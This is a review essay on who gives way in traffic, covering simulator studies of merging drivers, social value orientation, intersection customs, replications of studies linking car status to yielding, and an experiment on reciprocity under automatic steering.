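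Starting positions also affected how long the conflict lasted. Siebinga and colleagues measured the time from when the drivers took control until the cars were no longer on a collision course. This time was longest in the even start, where their regression gives about 1.6 seconds. It was about 0.6 seconds when the driver who went first had a 4-metre lead at equal speed. In most runs without a collision, the driver who went first began by accelerating and the other by slowing down, so most drivers had evidently read the situation while still in the tunnel.

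These results give reason not to infer drivers' character from who overtakes whom. *On Social Interactions of Merging Behaviors at Highway On-Ramps in Congested Traffic* classed a through driver who overtook the merging car as "rude" and one who let it in as "courteous". But almost any through driver may go first if their car is already ahead. Siebinga and colleagues don't deny that driving styles matter in real traffic, but they object to inferring a style from the order of the cars without accounting for where the cars started.

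### A driver with a plan, a belief and a limit on risk

The Delft group then tried to explain this behaviour without assuming that drivers constantly look for the best action. *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023) had proposed a framework based on satisficing, or settling for a good-enough solution. Drivers in this framework keep to a plan as long as it feels safe and reconsider only when it does not. *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2024) turned the framework into a working model of the experiment.

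Each simulated driver starts with a plan, which is a single acceleration to hold for the next six seconds. The driver chooses the one that minimises

J = Σ [(speed − preferred speed)² + acceleration²],

added up over those six seconds. The sum contains only the driver's own speed and comfort. Neither the other driver's delay nor the danger of a collision appears in it.

The drivers communicate only through the movement of their cars. Each perceives the other car's position and acceleration exactly but its speed with some error, so the same driver may brake in one run and accelerate in another that starts identically.

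From these observations, the driver forms a belief about where the other car will be at each quarter of a second over the next six seconds. For each moment, the belief is a spread of possible positions, centred on where the car would be if it kept its average acceleration from the last four seconds. The spread is wider if the other driver has been alternately speeding up and slowing down, because that makes them harder to predict. It also includes the possibility of surprises such as emergency braking.

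The driver then compares this plan with their belief about the other car to judge the risk, which is the perceived probability that the two cars will be in the same place at the same time. The driver carries on while this risk stays below an upper threshold. When it rises above the threshold, the driver looks for a new acceleration that lowers the risk enough while sacrificing as little speed and comfort as possible. If no such acceleration exists, a driver who is behind brakes fully and one who is ahead accelerates fully. Once the risk has stayed below a second, lower threshold for 1.6 seconds, the driver plans again and returns to the preferred speed. Both thresholds also shift slightly with relative position and speed, to reflect customs such as the following driver's duty to avoid a collision.

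Siebinga and colleagues fitted the model to the 18 participants by choosing the thresholds that best matched each person's change of speed one second after taking control. They tuned a few other settings by hand, such as the amount of noise, and then simulated all 990 runs. They did not fit the thresholds to which driver went first.

The simulated pairs still reproduced the main pattern. A projected lead made a driver more likely to go first and extra speed made the driver less likely to, although speed had a weaker effect than in people. The gaps between the cars were on average only 0.3 metres larger than in the human pairs, and the simulated pairs had 29 collisions compared with 28. The model also reproduced how people used the pedals. Human drivers held one acceleration and then switched abruptly to another, so their speed traces had straight lines and sharp corners.

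In one starting condition, the model wrongly brought a simulated driver from pair 1 to a complete stop in two of ten runs, after each driver had reacted to what the other was no longer doing. Human drivers sometimes misread each other in this way too, but they never stopped completely. The model also predicted the size of individual gaps poorly, and these varied a lot even within one pair.

The thresholds mostly explain which driver acts to avoid a collision. In pair 3, the left driver's upper threshold was 0.488 and the right driver's was 0.631. The left driver usually changed speed while the right driver barely did, and the simulated pair behaved the same way. But the driver who reacts less does not always go first. In pair 2, the left driver hardly reacted, yet had only about a 40% chance of going first from an even start, according to the regression. A driver who holds their speed may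 end up second because the other driver accelerates.

### Utility maximisers and good-enough drivers

Game-theoretic models such as the one behind the Highway 101 estimates assume that drivers maximise utility and know at least part of each other's utility function. Drivers in the Delft model don't need this knowledge, because they judge where the other car is going rather than what its driver wants. Siebinga and colleagues acknowledge that some game-theoretic methods estimate one unknown, such as the SVO angle, from recent movement, but the rest of the utility function still has to be known in advance.

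Siebinga and colleagues take the straight lines and sharp corners in the speed traces as evidence that people don't optimise continuously. They found the same pattern in earlier research on truck drivers in real traffic, so it is probably not just a product of the simulator. This is a good argument against models in which drivers adjust their acceleration at every moment, but a much weaker one against the idea that drivers weigh utility, because a driver could still weigh both people's outcomes at the few moments when they make a new plan. Siebinga and colleagues allow that drivers may partly optimise at those moments. An SVO term would fit easily into the planning step of their model.

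The model shows that purely self-interested drivers with different tolerances for risk can produce most of what the researchers observed, but it does not prove that regard for others played no part. A driver who wanted to spare the other person trouble would act early, and the fitting procedure would give that driver a low risk threshold. Some kindness could therefore be counted as caution here, just as some caution could be counted as kindness in the SVO estimates from Highway 101.

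### What is left for social value orientation

The SVO formula implies that orientation should matter less when one car is clearly ahead. Suppose two cars are travelling at the same speed and the left one is due to reach the merge point 4 metres ahead of the right one. The right driver has to drop back only another half metre to follow without touching the left car, whereas the left driver would have to drop back 8.5 metres to follow the right car.

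If each metre matters equally to a driver, yielding leaves the right driver 0.5 worse off and the left driver 8.5 better off. By the formula, the right driver should yield at any angle above about 3°, while the left driver should yield only above 87°. Nearly everybody's angle is between these, so two prosocial drivers would choose the same order as two individualists. Even a right driver at 0° would yield, because the left driver is certain to keep going.

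| Lead of the car in front | Driver behind yields above | Driver in front yields above |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 3° | 87° |
| 2 m | 21° | 69° |
| 0 | 45° | 45° |

At a lead of 2 metres, a driver behind with an SVO angle of 30° would yield willingly, but one at 10° would yield only if the driver in front clearly would not. With no lead, two drivers below 45° would each prefer the other to yield, and a difference in orientation could decide which one does. The Delft results are therefore compatible with SVO but aren't evidence for it, because the risk model predicts much the same pattern.

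Siebinga and colleagues conclude that modelling individual preferences is useful only in the limited set of situations where neither driver has much of an advantage. Their experiment shows that a clear advantage usually determines who goes first, but it can't show how often drivers on real roads meet without one, because most of the 11 starts favoured one driver by design. They had used a pilot to find where the advantage passes from one driver to the other, and deliberately left that region out, apart from the even start. That was sensible for studying how drivers resolve conflicts with a likely outcome.

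Even when two drivers are nearly tied, chance as well as orientation would affect who goes first. In one of the simulations that Siebinga and colleagues ran to test their framework, two drivers started level and at the same speed. The one with the higher tolerance for risk held their speed for longer and went first, as one might expect of a more aggressive driver. When the researchers slightly changed the cautious driver's lower risk threshold, that driver accelerated instead of braking and went first. In a real encounter, a small error in judging speed might also change who goes first.

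The experiment was also poorly suited to revealing differences in regard for others. The volunteers were 25 years old on average, all of them had met their partner beforehand, and most pairs already knew each other. They merged with the same person 110 times, under no time pressure and with the same instruction to keep their speed. Siebinga and colleagues accept that facing a known person may have made the participants more courteous, and that the mild penalty for a collision may have made them bolder. They argue that these effects are unlikely to change the comparison between starting conditions, and they found no sign of learning after the practice runs. That is a reasonable defence of the finding about position and speed, but politeness between people who know each other could easily hide a difference between prosocial and individualistic drivers.

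The drivers did not take an SVO test either, and because the pairs were fixed, the data cannot show whether the left driver in pair 3 would have yielded to other partners too. Testing orientation in this simulator would require rotating partners and many more trials in which neither driver starts with a clear advantage.

Other simplifications probably made position look more important than it is on the road. Participants did not have to steer or consider right of way, there was no other traffic around them, and the view from above made distances easy to judge. Siebinga and colleagues expect traffic rules to weaken the effect of starting positions but not remove it. There is some support for applying the work to real roads, as Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov (2026) report in *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* that a 2025 version of the risk model generalised well to realistic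 merges.

### Judging automated drivers by how people experience them

Mohammad and colleagues used the same 11 starts to test whether general-purpose language models could stand in for human drivers in simulations. They tested OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, using separate copies of the same model to drive the two cars.

| | Human pairs | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
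| Runs ending in a collision | 2.8% | 0% | 25.5% |
| Average gap at the merge point | 3.85 m | 9.28 m | 3.84 m |
| Runs in which both drivers clearly changed speed | 53% | 94.5% | 42.7% |

Both models let the car with the larger projected lead go first more often, as people did. With the standard prompt, neither reproduced the human tendency for the faster car to go second. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average gap matched the human average almost to the centimetre, but the model still crashed in a quarter of its runs, so a human-like average is weak evidence that a driver is safe.

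Even a good safety record doesn't show how an AV affects the people around it. Some AV software predicts how people will respond to the vehicle's movements and plans accordingly, but developers have mostly tested such software on simulated drivers. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) proposes testing it with people and measuring four things: how safe and comfortable the human driver feels, how the driver interprets the AV's behaviour, how much effort the encounter takes, and how well the AV completes the manoeuvre.

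Scarì and colleagues tested this with 20 drivers in a virtual-reality simulator. This time the participants sat inside the car, steered, and merged from a ramp onto a highway with an 80 km/h limit. Each drove 40 runs, half against another participant and half against an AV that used a well-known planner of this kind. The researchers told them that the other car would always be driven by another participant.

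The AV did fairly well on the usual measures. Who went first depended on the type of partner only when the participant was on the ramp. There were 11 collisions with the AV and three between humans. Scarì and colleagues found that this difference was not statistically significant, but collisions were so rare that the test could easily have missed a real increase.

The other measures showed a clearer difference. Participants looked at the AV for longer than at a human-driven car, both on the highway and on the ramp. By the end of the merge, they also reported feeling safe less often with the AV. Thirteen of the 20 noticed that cars of different colours behaved differently, although nobody had told them that two of the colours belonged to AVs. One wrote that the green car "didn't know what he wanted to do". The comparison has weaknesses. The simulator had no rear-view mirrors, the headsets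 were tiring, and asking about colours may have encouraged people to remember differences. The study also tested only one planner, which the researchers had to retune for their simulator.

Of the 13 who noticed a difference, five said they took the initiative, for example by speeding up to get ahead of the AV. Seven became more cautious, and one of these let the AVs go first because they seemed reckless.

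## Who gives way at intersections: informal rules, place and the kind of driver

Neither driver in the Delft simulator had right of way, so both had little except position and speed to guide them. At most real intersections, the law gives one driver priority even without signals, and a driver who obeyed it would go or wait for reasons unrelated to the other driver. But drivers follow some priority rules closely and pay little attention to other ones.

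### Written rules and the rules drivers use

Björklund and Åberg (2005), in *Driver behaviour in intersections*, asked 1,276 Swedish drivers how often they would yield to another driver in ten imaginary crossing situations. They told the drivers each time that neither road was the major one, so the law required them to yield to traffic from the right. The answers depended a good deal on the direction the other car came from, but also on the width of the roads and the other driver's behaviour, neither of which matters under the right-hand rule. When behaviour that supplements or contradicts the law becomes common at an intersection, Björklund and Åberg take it as a sign that drivers are using an informal traffic rule.

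The drivers fell into four groups: those who rarely yielded, those who always yielded, those who mostly followed the right-hand rule, and those whose behaviour changed from one intersection to the next. These differences in strategy don't necessarily reflect differences in social value orientation (SVO), since a driver who always yields may be generous, nervous or unsure of the rule.

All these answers describe what people believe they do. Björklund's doctoral thesis, *Driver Interaction* (2005), includes both the Swedish survey and a small field study at intersections and roundabouts, which was done partly to check how far such self-reports can be trusted. Björklund still concludes that drivers rely on road design and each other's behaviour as well as on the law.

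At the University of Iowa, Kitazaki and Myhre studied what the other driver can do to change the outcome in *Effects of Non-Verbal Communication Cues on Decisions and Confidence of Drivers*. They interviewed 65 drivers about a car due to reach an uncontrolled intersection at the same moment as their own. Each participant watched an overhead animation that stopped before the cars met, then rated how often they yielded in similar situations, from 1 (never) to 5 (always), and how confident they were about the other driver's intentions. For 32 participants, the two cars were going straight across each other's path, and the car on the right had priority. For the other 33, one car was turning left across the other's path, and the car going straight had priority.

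Among participants, 87% knew the right-hand rule and 99% knew the left-turn rule, but only the left-turn rule affected whether they said they would yield when the other car kept a constant speed. Those turning left usually said they would yield, and were confident about it, while those going straight said so less often. When the cars were crossing, participants mostly said they would yield whether or not they had priority, and they had little confidence in their reading of the other driver.

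If both drivers at such a crossing did what they reported, both would stop. This is the deadlock that made the lower left cell of the merging payoff table so unattractive. More regard for others would not solve it, because it would make both drivers more willing to wait. They lack a way of knowing which of them will go.

The other driver's signals could supply this. The table shows how each signal changed reported yielding, compared with a car that kept a constant speed.

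| Other driver's signal | Crossing, other has priority | Crossing, participant has priority | Participant turns left, other has priority | Other turns left, participant has priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds up | No change | More yielding | No change | No change |
| Slows down | Less | Less | No change | Less |
| Speeds up and holds up a palm | More | More | No change | More |
| Slows down and waves the participant on | Less | Less | Less | Less |

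When the other driver slowed down at a crossing, participants were less likely to yield but no more confident about going, presumably because drivers slow for intersections anyway. When the other driver also waved, participants were even less likely to yield and more confident about going.

The left-turn rule was harder to override. Participants turning left yielded less only when the other car slowed and its driver also waved, and even then they were less confident than usual. Participants with priority over a left-turning car gave way more often if its driver sped up and held up a palm. Their average rating was 4.12, still below the 4.94 that participants gave for the same signal when the other car had priority.

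Kitazaki and Myhre recommend that an automated vehicle (AV) yield to a driver who is clearly coming, regardless of who has priority, and that it show it is yielding by both slowing down and giving some equivalent of the wave. The results support the second recommendation well, since slowing alone left people unsure. But participants had unlimited time to decide, and an experimenter explained every situation aloud and demonstrated the gestures in person. Drivers on the road have only a few seconds and may not see a hand behind a windscreen. The researchers also note that drivers do not commonly use the raised palm as a signal.

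### Rules that change with the place

Kitazaki and Myhre mention another rule that drivers at these intersections might be using, that whoever arrives first goes first. In their scenarios this would be an informal rule that competes with the legal one, but at a four-way stop in California it is close to the law. Piff (2012), in *On Wealth and Wrongdoing*, cites the state's vehicle code as requiring drivers to yield to any car that has already arrived from a different road. A driver who waits for an earlier arrival may therefore be following a local custom in one place and a legal duty in another. Software that learned in one place to treat this waiting as a sign of generosity would misjudge drivers in the other.

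*Sharing social space with strangers*, which draws on ten focus groups, found that people saw courtesy on the road as reciprocal and expected a favour to be acknowledged, typically with a wave. How much courtesy they expected depended on the kind of encounter. They also described how they respond when others break these informal rules, and Björklund's thesis suggests that one irritated driver may irritate others. An AV that accepts an offered gap without acknowledgement might annoy the person who offered it, even if it has driven safely.

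Such customs are difficult to compare across countries. *Strangers in a Strange Land* (Goedicke, Zolkov and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier attempts, most of which studied drivers one at a time. In a 1989 simulation of a pedestrian crossing, West German drivers took fewer risks than American or Spanish ones. In 2010, American drivers in a simulator drove more slowly than Korean drivers and kept to their lanes better. These results concern risk and speed, and they are hard to use for predicting which of two drivers will go first.

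Goedicke and colleagues also object, with good reason, to comparing countries by questionnaire, because this treats a driving culture as the sum of its drivers' personalities. If drivers in one city go in order of arrival and drivers in another yield to the right, the two groups could have the same spread of SVO angles and still behave differently at intersections. A driver from one city might look selfish or timid in the other without being either. Some researchers attribute certain crashes to such encounters, in which people from different social groups read the same situation differently.

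Goedicke and colleagues built a portable virtual-reality simulator for two drivers to study these encounters directly, and tried it in the United States and Israel. Each driver wears a headset with a hand-tracking sensor and uses a steering wheel and pedals. Once the cars are within 20 metres of each other, each driver can see the other's head and hands, so they can use gestures like those in the Iowa interviews. Because the equipment is small and the scenarios are the same everywhere, researchers can put pairs of drivers from different places in identical situations and compare, for example, how much they rely on gestures or how long they wait.

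### Whether expensive cars give way less

If some drivers yield less because they care less about other people, an AV would benefit from recognising them from outside. Piff, Stancato and colleagues (2012), in *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior*, proposed the status of the car as a clue, which a camera could detect. They argued that wealth makes people less dependent on others and therefore more focused on themselves.

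On two Friday afternoons in June 2011, observers stood out of sight at a busy four-way stop in the San Francisco Bay Area. They rated approaching cars from 1 (lowest status) to 5 (highest) by make, age and appearance, then recorded whether each driver cut in before their turn. In a companion study, an observer at a marked crosswalk recorded whether drivers gave way to a research team member waiting to cross. Piff's dissertation gives the counts.

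| Status of car | Cut in at the four-way stop | Failed to yield at the crosswalk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 2 of 26 (8%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 2 | 2 of 33 (6%) | 8 of 28 (29%) |
| 3 | 15 of 114 (13%) | 19 of 61 (31%) |
| 4 | 7 of 74 (9%) | 20 of 45 (44%) |
| 5 (highest) | 8 of 27 (30%) | 6 of 13 (46%) |
| All | 34 of 274 (12%) | 53 of 152 (35%) |

At the four-way stop, the regression coefficient for the car's status was 0.36 (standard error 0.18). Each step up the status scale raised the odds of cutting in by about 43%, with a 95% confidence interval from barely above zero to about 100%. The correlation between status and cutting in was only 0.12, so status accounted for between 1 and 2% of the variation.

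The result also depends heavily on the 27 cars in the top category. There is no clear trend among the other 247. A simple trend test on all the counts gives a p-value of 0.045, just under the usual limit of 0.05. If one of the eight top-category drivers who cut in had waited, the p-value would have been about 0.09. The crosswalk counts rise more steadily, although the lowest category had only five cars.

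It must have been hard to judge whose turn it was. When an observed car arrived, cars were already waiting on an average of 2.7 of the three other approaches, so a driver could lose track of the order and cut in by mistake. The same observers also rated each car just before deciding whether its driver had cut in. They did not know the hypothesis, but having just noted down an expensive car may have made them a little quicker to see its driver as pushy.

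The two traffic studies were part of a set of seven, all of which found that people of higher social class behaved less ethically. The psychologist Gregory Francis thought these results were too good to be true, as Neuroskeptic explains in *Rich People May Not Be So Unethical*. Each study was small, and even if the effect were real and as large as reported, each had only about a 50 to 88% chance of detecting it. Francis calculated that the chance of all seven succeeding was about 2%. He suspected that unsuccessful studies had gone unreported, or that the researchers had run the studies in a way that made positive results more likely. Piff and colleagues denied having any unpublished experiments and disputed the assumptions behind the 2%. Neuroskeptic notes that even if Francis is right, the effect may still exist but be smaller than reported.

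Later field studies are more informative than this dispute. Jung, Smeets and colleagues (2023), in *Social status and unethical behavior*, repeated both traffic studies with larger samples and a preregistered plan. According to the University of Amsterdam (2023), they returned to Berkeley, where the original team had worked, after smaller attempts in Maastricht, Aachen and Rotterdam had also failed to reproduce the result. *The relationship between social class and unethical and prosocial (traffic) behavior* (2023) reports two studies in Austria. One repeated the crosswalk study in a small Tyrolean city, and the other, in Innsbruck, used an unmarked crossing where drivers had no legal duty to stop. On the other side of the debate, the online repository *cutting bayesian* describes observations of drivers at all-way stops across Southern California.

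| Study | Situation | Observations | Did higher-status cars give way less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piff and colleagues | Four-way stop | 274 | Yes |
| *cutting bayesian* | All-way stops | 759 | Yes |
| Jung and colleagues | Cutting off other drivers | 683 | No significant difference |
| Piff and colleagues | Marked crosswalk | 152 | Yes |
| Jung and colleagues | Crosswalk | 394 | No significant difference |
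| *The relationship between social class and unethical and prosocial (traffic) behavior* | Marked crosswalk | 374 | No significant difference |
| *The relationship between social class and unethical and prosocial (traffic) behavior* | Unmarked crossing | 365 | No significant difference |

In encounters between drivers, the largest sample supports the original finding, but the replication with a registered plan does not. In encounters with pedestrians, the evidence is mostly against it, although some null results are stronger than others. The confidence interval from the marked crosswalk in Tyrol just includes an effect as large as the original, while the one from Innsbruck excludes an effect that large. Innsbruck is also the best test of courtesy because stopping there was voluntary. Of 365 drivers there, 176 stopped for the pedestrian, and those in cheap cars were no more likely to stop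 than those in expensive ones.

Coughenour and colleagues also found a link between car value and yielding at crosswalks in the Las Vegas area. According to Streetsblog California's *Study* (2020), drivers were 3% less likely to yield for every extra $1,000 their car was worth. The researchers suggested that drivers of expensive cars might feel superior to others on the road. But as MinnPost's *People who drive expensive cars are less likely to yield to pedestrians* (2020) notes, the study was small, covered only two crosswalks, and did not ask drivers why they failed to yield.

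Even a reliable link between the type of car and yielding would be hard to interpret as a difference in drivers' regard for others. That interpretation assumes that a car reflects its driver's social class, although some people spend most of what they have on an impressive car. It also assumes that class reflects how much drivers care about other people, and *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries* generally found the opposite of what Piff and colleagues had assumed. In most of its samples, people of higher class were less likely to deceive somebody in a hypothetical negotiation. An expensive car may also accelerate faster, which makes a given gap easier to take. For the same reasons, the null results do not show that regard for others is unimportant in traffic, only that an AV should not try to infer it from the make of a car.

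Differences between places were much larger. At the marked crosswalk in Tyrol, 19% of drivers failed to yield. In the Bay Area, 35% failed to yield in the original study and 44% in the replication. In Las Vegas, drivers failed to yield to white participants 69% of the time and to Black participants 75% of the time. The roads also differed in width, speed and layout, so these figures don't measure local custom alone. Still, an AV would predict yielding better from the crossing's location than from the price of the other car.

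The gap between white and Black pedestrians in Las Vegas raises a different problem for SVO, because the formula gives each driver one angle regardless of who the other person is. If drivers give more weight to some strangers than to others, a single angle will be wrong for many of their encounters. In the original Bay Area study, drivers were also more likely to cut off men than women, although the Austrian crosswalk study found no such difference.

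### Questionnaires about considerate driving

Asking drivers about themselves is a more direct way to learn what kind of driver they are. Şahin Ippoliti, Colley and colleagues (2025), in *SPAT*, review questionnaires for this. Most of the older ones, such as the Driver Behavior Questionnaire, focus on errors, violations and anger. The Positive Driver Behavior Scale added politeness, and the Prosocial and Aggressive Driving Inventory measures considerate and aggressive driving separately. Its developers define prosocial driving partly as behaviour that helps to "promote effective cooperation with others in the driving environment".

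On a questionnaire with two scales, the same driver can score high on both, a combination that an SVO angle cannot easily represent because it puts each driver at a single point between competitive and altruistic. An example would be someone who waves cars in from side streets and then tailgates on the highway.

It is less clear how well such scores predict whether a driver will yield. Goedicke and colleagues describe a comparison of Finland, Great Britain, Greece, Iran, the Netherlands and Turkey, in which differences in self-reported violations and errors corresponded to differences in the countries' accident rates. But a pattern among six national averages is weak evidence of what one driver will do at one intersection. Drivers may also differ in how honestly or accurately they report their own behaviour. Şahin Ippoliti and colleagues cite more relevant research by Sikkenk and Terken,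 who found that decisions about right of way depended on the driver's personal style and on how vulnerable the other road user was.

Şahin Ippoliti and colleagues developed a scale that measures how other people see a road user's behaviour in a particular situation. They showed 318 people in the United States four illustrated scenes, including one where a driver yields to a pedestrian and one where a driver takes the pedestrian's right of way. The participants rated the behaviour on pairs of opposites such as "courteous" and "impolite". The researchers kept 12 pairs and sorted them into three groups they called socialness, awareness and predictability.

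People therefore seem able to distinguish, at least partly, between a driver who is kind, one who has noticed them, and one whose next move they can predict. An AV could do well on one of these and badly on another. The distinction was less clear in some scenes than in others. For the driver who yielded, the initial analysis suggested only two groups, but the researchers chose three because that fit the four scenes best overall. When a driver gives way, onlookers may not clearly separate kindness from attentiveness.

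Şahin Ippoliti and colleagues also list Schwarting and colleagues' work on Highway 101 as having used the SVO questionnaire. The drivers in that work never took the questionnaire, so it can't be used to link people's answers to how they drive.

Testing that link directly would not require an enormous sample. If SVO predicted yielding as well as it predicted cooperation in Murphy and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma (a correlation of 0.239), a study that observed each driver once would need about 135 drivers to have an 80% chance of detecting the link. If the correlation were only 0.12, like the one between car status and cutting in, it would need about 540. Observing each driver in several encounters would reduce these numbers. The encounters would also have to leave the driver a real choice. The Iowa crossings, where people knew the rule but did not rely on it, would suit this better than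 a left turn, where most drivers follow the law.

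## Taking turns to give way, with and without machine assistance

Drivers who meet repeatedly have a reason to yield even if they don't care about each other, because the favour may be returned. People in the focus groups described road courtesy as reciprocal, but a single encounter can't show whether a driver who gives way expects anything in return. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) had pairs of people meet on the same road ten times. They gave some pairs cars that could brake or steer automatically, to see how this affected giving way.

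### Ten rounds on a single lane

The 300 participants drove from home, using a web browser to control small robot cars in a model landscape. In each of the 150 pairs, the two cars started at opposite ends of a single lane and headed towards each other. Participants saw the road through a camera on their car. They could change speed or move off the lane to let the other car pass, but their car lost 75% of its speed off the lane. In each round, a bonus of $1.50 shrank steadily to zero over 30 seconds, and a crash left both drivers with nothing. Each driver therefore wanted to stay on the lane while the other left it, as in the game of chicken.

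The two drivers in a pair always had the same equipment and knew it, and most pairs kept that equipment for all ten rounds. Manual cars only warned their drivers that something was close ahead. Cars with automatic braking also stopped once at a fixed distance, after which one driver still had to make room. Cars with automatic steering swerved off the lane at the last moment if the driver had not. A fourth group had both systems.

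Half of these pairs could also send each other two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!". A message appeared only if the other driver could see the sender's car.

The table shows how often exactly one driver gave way, and how often this was part of a sequence in which the two drivers took turns. Each value covers 15 pairs and 150 rounds.

| Assistance | One driver gave way, no messages | Turn-taking, no messages | Turn-taking, with messages |
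|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 48.6% | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 4.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | Similar to braking alone | 5.3% | 5.3% |

In manual driving without messages, the cars crashed in 10.7% of rounds. In about 55%, both drivers left the lane, so neither used the room the other had made. In the Iowa interviews, people mostly said they would wait at crossings whether or not they had priority, which suggests the same problem there.

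Turn-taking needs two steps, and Shirado and colleagues found that different things helped with each. First, one driver has to give way without knowing whether the other will return the favour. This worked best when the driver moved over slowly and from far away, which gave the other time to notice and keep going. Second, the other driver has to give way in the next round, and pairs who had exchanged messages were more likely to do so.

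Automatic braking helped with the first step by slowing the cars down. But with automatic steering, drivers approached each other faster, and in about 97% of cases they had not moved over by the time the warning came. Even when one driver swerved early, it was probably too late for the other to benefit. Drivers with automatic steering also sent messages less often, 15.3% of the time compared with 42.3% in manual driving. Many of those messages never arrived because the cars had already passed each other.

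The evidence for the effect of messages is weaker than it appears from the percentages. Pairs took turns in 24.7% of rounds, or 37 of 150, and four of the 15 pairs could have accounted for nearly all of these. The evidence for the effect of automatic steering is much stronger, since none of the 30 pairs who had it without automatic braking ever took turns.

### How automatic steering changes the payoffs

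Shirado and colleagues describe the game with three quantities. A driver who has the lane to themselves earns *b*. Leaving the lane costs *c*, and a last-moment swerve by the machine costs *c\**. For illustration, suppose *b* is $1.50, *c* is $0.50 and *c\** is $0.30. The table gives one driver's earnings for each combination of choices.

| Driver's choice | Other driver goes straight | Other driver swerves |
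|---|---|---|
| Swerve | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Go straight, manual car | $0 | $1.50 |
| Go straight, automatic steering | $1.20 | $1.50 |

In a manual car, the best choice depends on what the other driver does, as in any game of chicken. Two self-interested drivers who play only once and can't tell what the other will do would each go straight a third of the time, because going straight and swerving then both earn $1.00 on average. They would crash in 11% of rounds, both swerve in 44%, and have only one driver give way in 44%. The real drivers without messages did about as badly. They crashed in 11% of rounds, both swerved in 55%, and only one gave way in 35%.

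With automatic steering, a driver earns more by going straight whatever the other driver does: $1.20 instead of $1.00 if the other goes straight, and $1.50 instead of $1.00 if the other swerves. Drivers therefore no longer have to guess what the other will do. Both go straight, the machines swerve, and each driver earns $1.20.

They could still do slightly better by taking turns. Each would earn $1.50 in one round and $1.00 in the next, an average of $1.25. In general, each earns *b* − *c*/2 per round by taking turns and *b* − *c\** by relying on the machines, so they earn more by taking turns only if *c\** is greater than *c*/2, which is $0.25 here.

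Shirado and colleagues say that automatic steering turns chicken into a prisoner's dilemma, which is right for two rounds taken together. If both drivers take turns giving way, each earns $2.50, and if neither ever gives way, each earns $2.40. But a driver who accepts the favour and doesn't return it earns $2.70, and the other earns $2.20. The claim isn't quite right for a single round with these amounts, because two drivers who both go straight earn more than two who both swerve.

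The payoff lost in an automatic swerve also determines how much a driver would have to care about others to yield. The last column below applies the SVO formula to a single round in which the other driver is certain to go straight.

| Equipment | Each driver's earnings if both go straight | Average earnings from taking turns | SVO angle above which a driver yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual car | $0 | $1.25 | −34° |
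| Steering, *c\** = $0.60 | $0.90 | $1.25 | −9° |
| Steering, *c\** = $0.30 | $1.20 | $1.25 | 34° |
| Steering, *c\** = $0.20 | $1.30 | $1.25 | 56° |

In a manual car, even a mildly competitive driver yields to avoid a crash. If an automatic swerve costs $0.30, yielding costs the driver $0.20 and gains the other driver $0.30, so only someone with a social value orientation above 34° would yield. If the swerve costs $0.20, yielding costs the driver $0.30 and gains the other only $0.20. Someone who weighted both people's earnings equally would then be right to go straight, because yielding would reduce their combined earnings by $0.10.

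The decline in yielding probably cost drivers little. Drivers with automatic steering earned more than those in any other condition, including the pairs who successfully took turns. Among drivers who could send messages, the average was about $0.65 a round with automatic steering and $0.56 in manual cars. Part of the gain came from driving faster, which the simple payoffs leave out. Still, if sharing the road under automatic steering earned both drivers more than taking turns did, the near disappearance of yielding is poor evidence that people had stopped caring about each other.

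Shirado and colleagues describe the difference in earnings as a 14.7% surcharge that manual drivers paid for the opportunity to reciprocate. But the researchers assigned the cars, so nobody chose to pay the surcharge, and it doesn't show how much drivers valued the opportunity. People were more satisfied with a partner who had given way to them, regardless of how much they earned, which is a better sign that they valued courtesy.

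### Whether payoffs explain everything

Automatic braking and automatic steering had opposite effects, which Shirado and colleagues attribute to braking supporting the driver's decision and steering replacing it. The payoffs offer a simpler explanation. After an automatic stop, the cars still face each other, and neither driver earns anything until one of them moves over. An automatic swerve lets both cars pass without further action by either driver.

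The researchers designed the condition with both systems to separate these explanations. In it, the car first stopped and then, if the driver kept going, slowed by 75% and swerved. The automatic swerve therefore cost more than giving way, as in the $0.60 row of the table, so drivers again had a self-interested reason to yield to someone going straight. They yielded about as often as drivers with braking alone, as expected from the payoffs.

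But turn-taking stayed at 5.3% even when these drivers could send messages, although taking turns would have earned them the most. Shirado and colleagues suggest that drivers who know the car will prevent a collision stop seeing the encounter as a problem they share with the other person. These drivers also sent few messages, which is consistent with that explanation.

Another possible reason is that drivers made less effort to coordinate because failure cost them so little. With an automatic swerve at $0.60, a driver who refuses to yield to somebody going straight earns $0.90 instead of $1.00, while in a manual car the same mistake costs the whole dollar. The evidence is also thin, since the gap between 5.3% and 24.7% amounts to 29 rounds and could come from about three pairs.

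Shirado describes the result of automatic steering as successful coordination between people who have no willingness to coordinate, in his slides *AI-Powered Individualism and Relational AI* (2025). This seems a fair description of the driving. The cars pass each other safely, and an observer who saw only their paths might mistake two automatic swerves for mutual courtesy.

### After the assistance is gone

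Another 30 pairs, all of whom could send messages, changed equipment halfway through, and the researchers told them about the change before the sixth round. The 15 pairs who switched from manual cars to automatic steering adapted quickly, driving faster, swerving later, sending fewer messages and giving way less often.

The other 15 began with automatic steering and then lost it. In the next five rounds, they did not give way significantly more often than expected had they kept the assistance (P = 0.826). Their driving and use of messages did not change significantly either. Shirado and colleagues conclude that the effect of the assistance persists and that recovery may take time and effort.

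A lack of practice at taking turns does not obviously explain how these pairs behaved, because pairs in the main experiment showed no sign of gradually changing their behaviour over ten rounds. However, 15 pairs and five rounds are too few to rule out a moderate recovery. Five rounds with one partner, a few minutes of driving at most, also cannot show what would happen to somebody who drove an assisted car for a year and then borrowed a manual one.

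### Real cars and virtual cars

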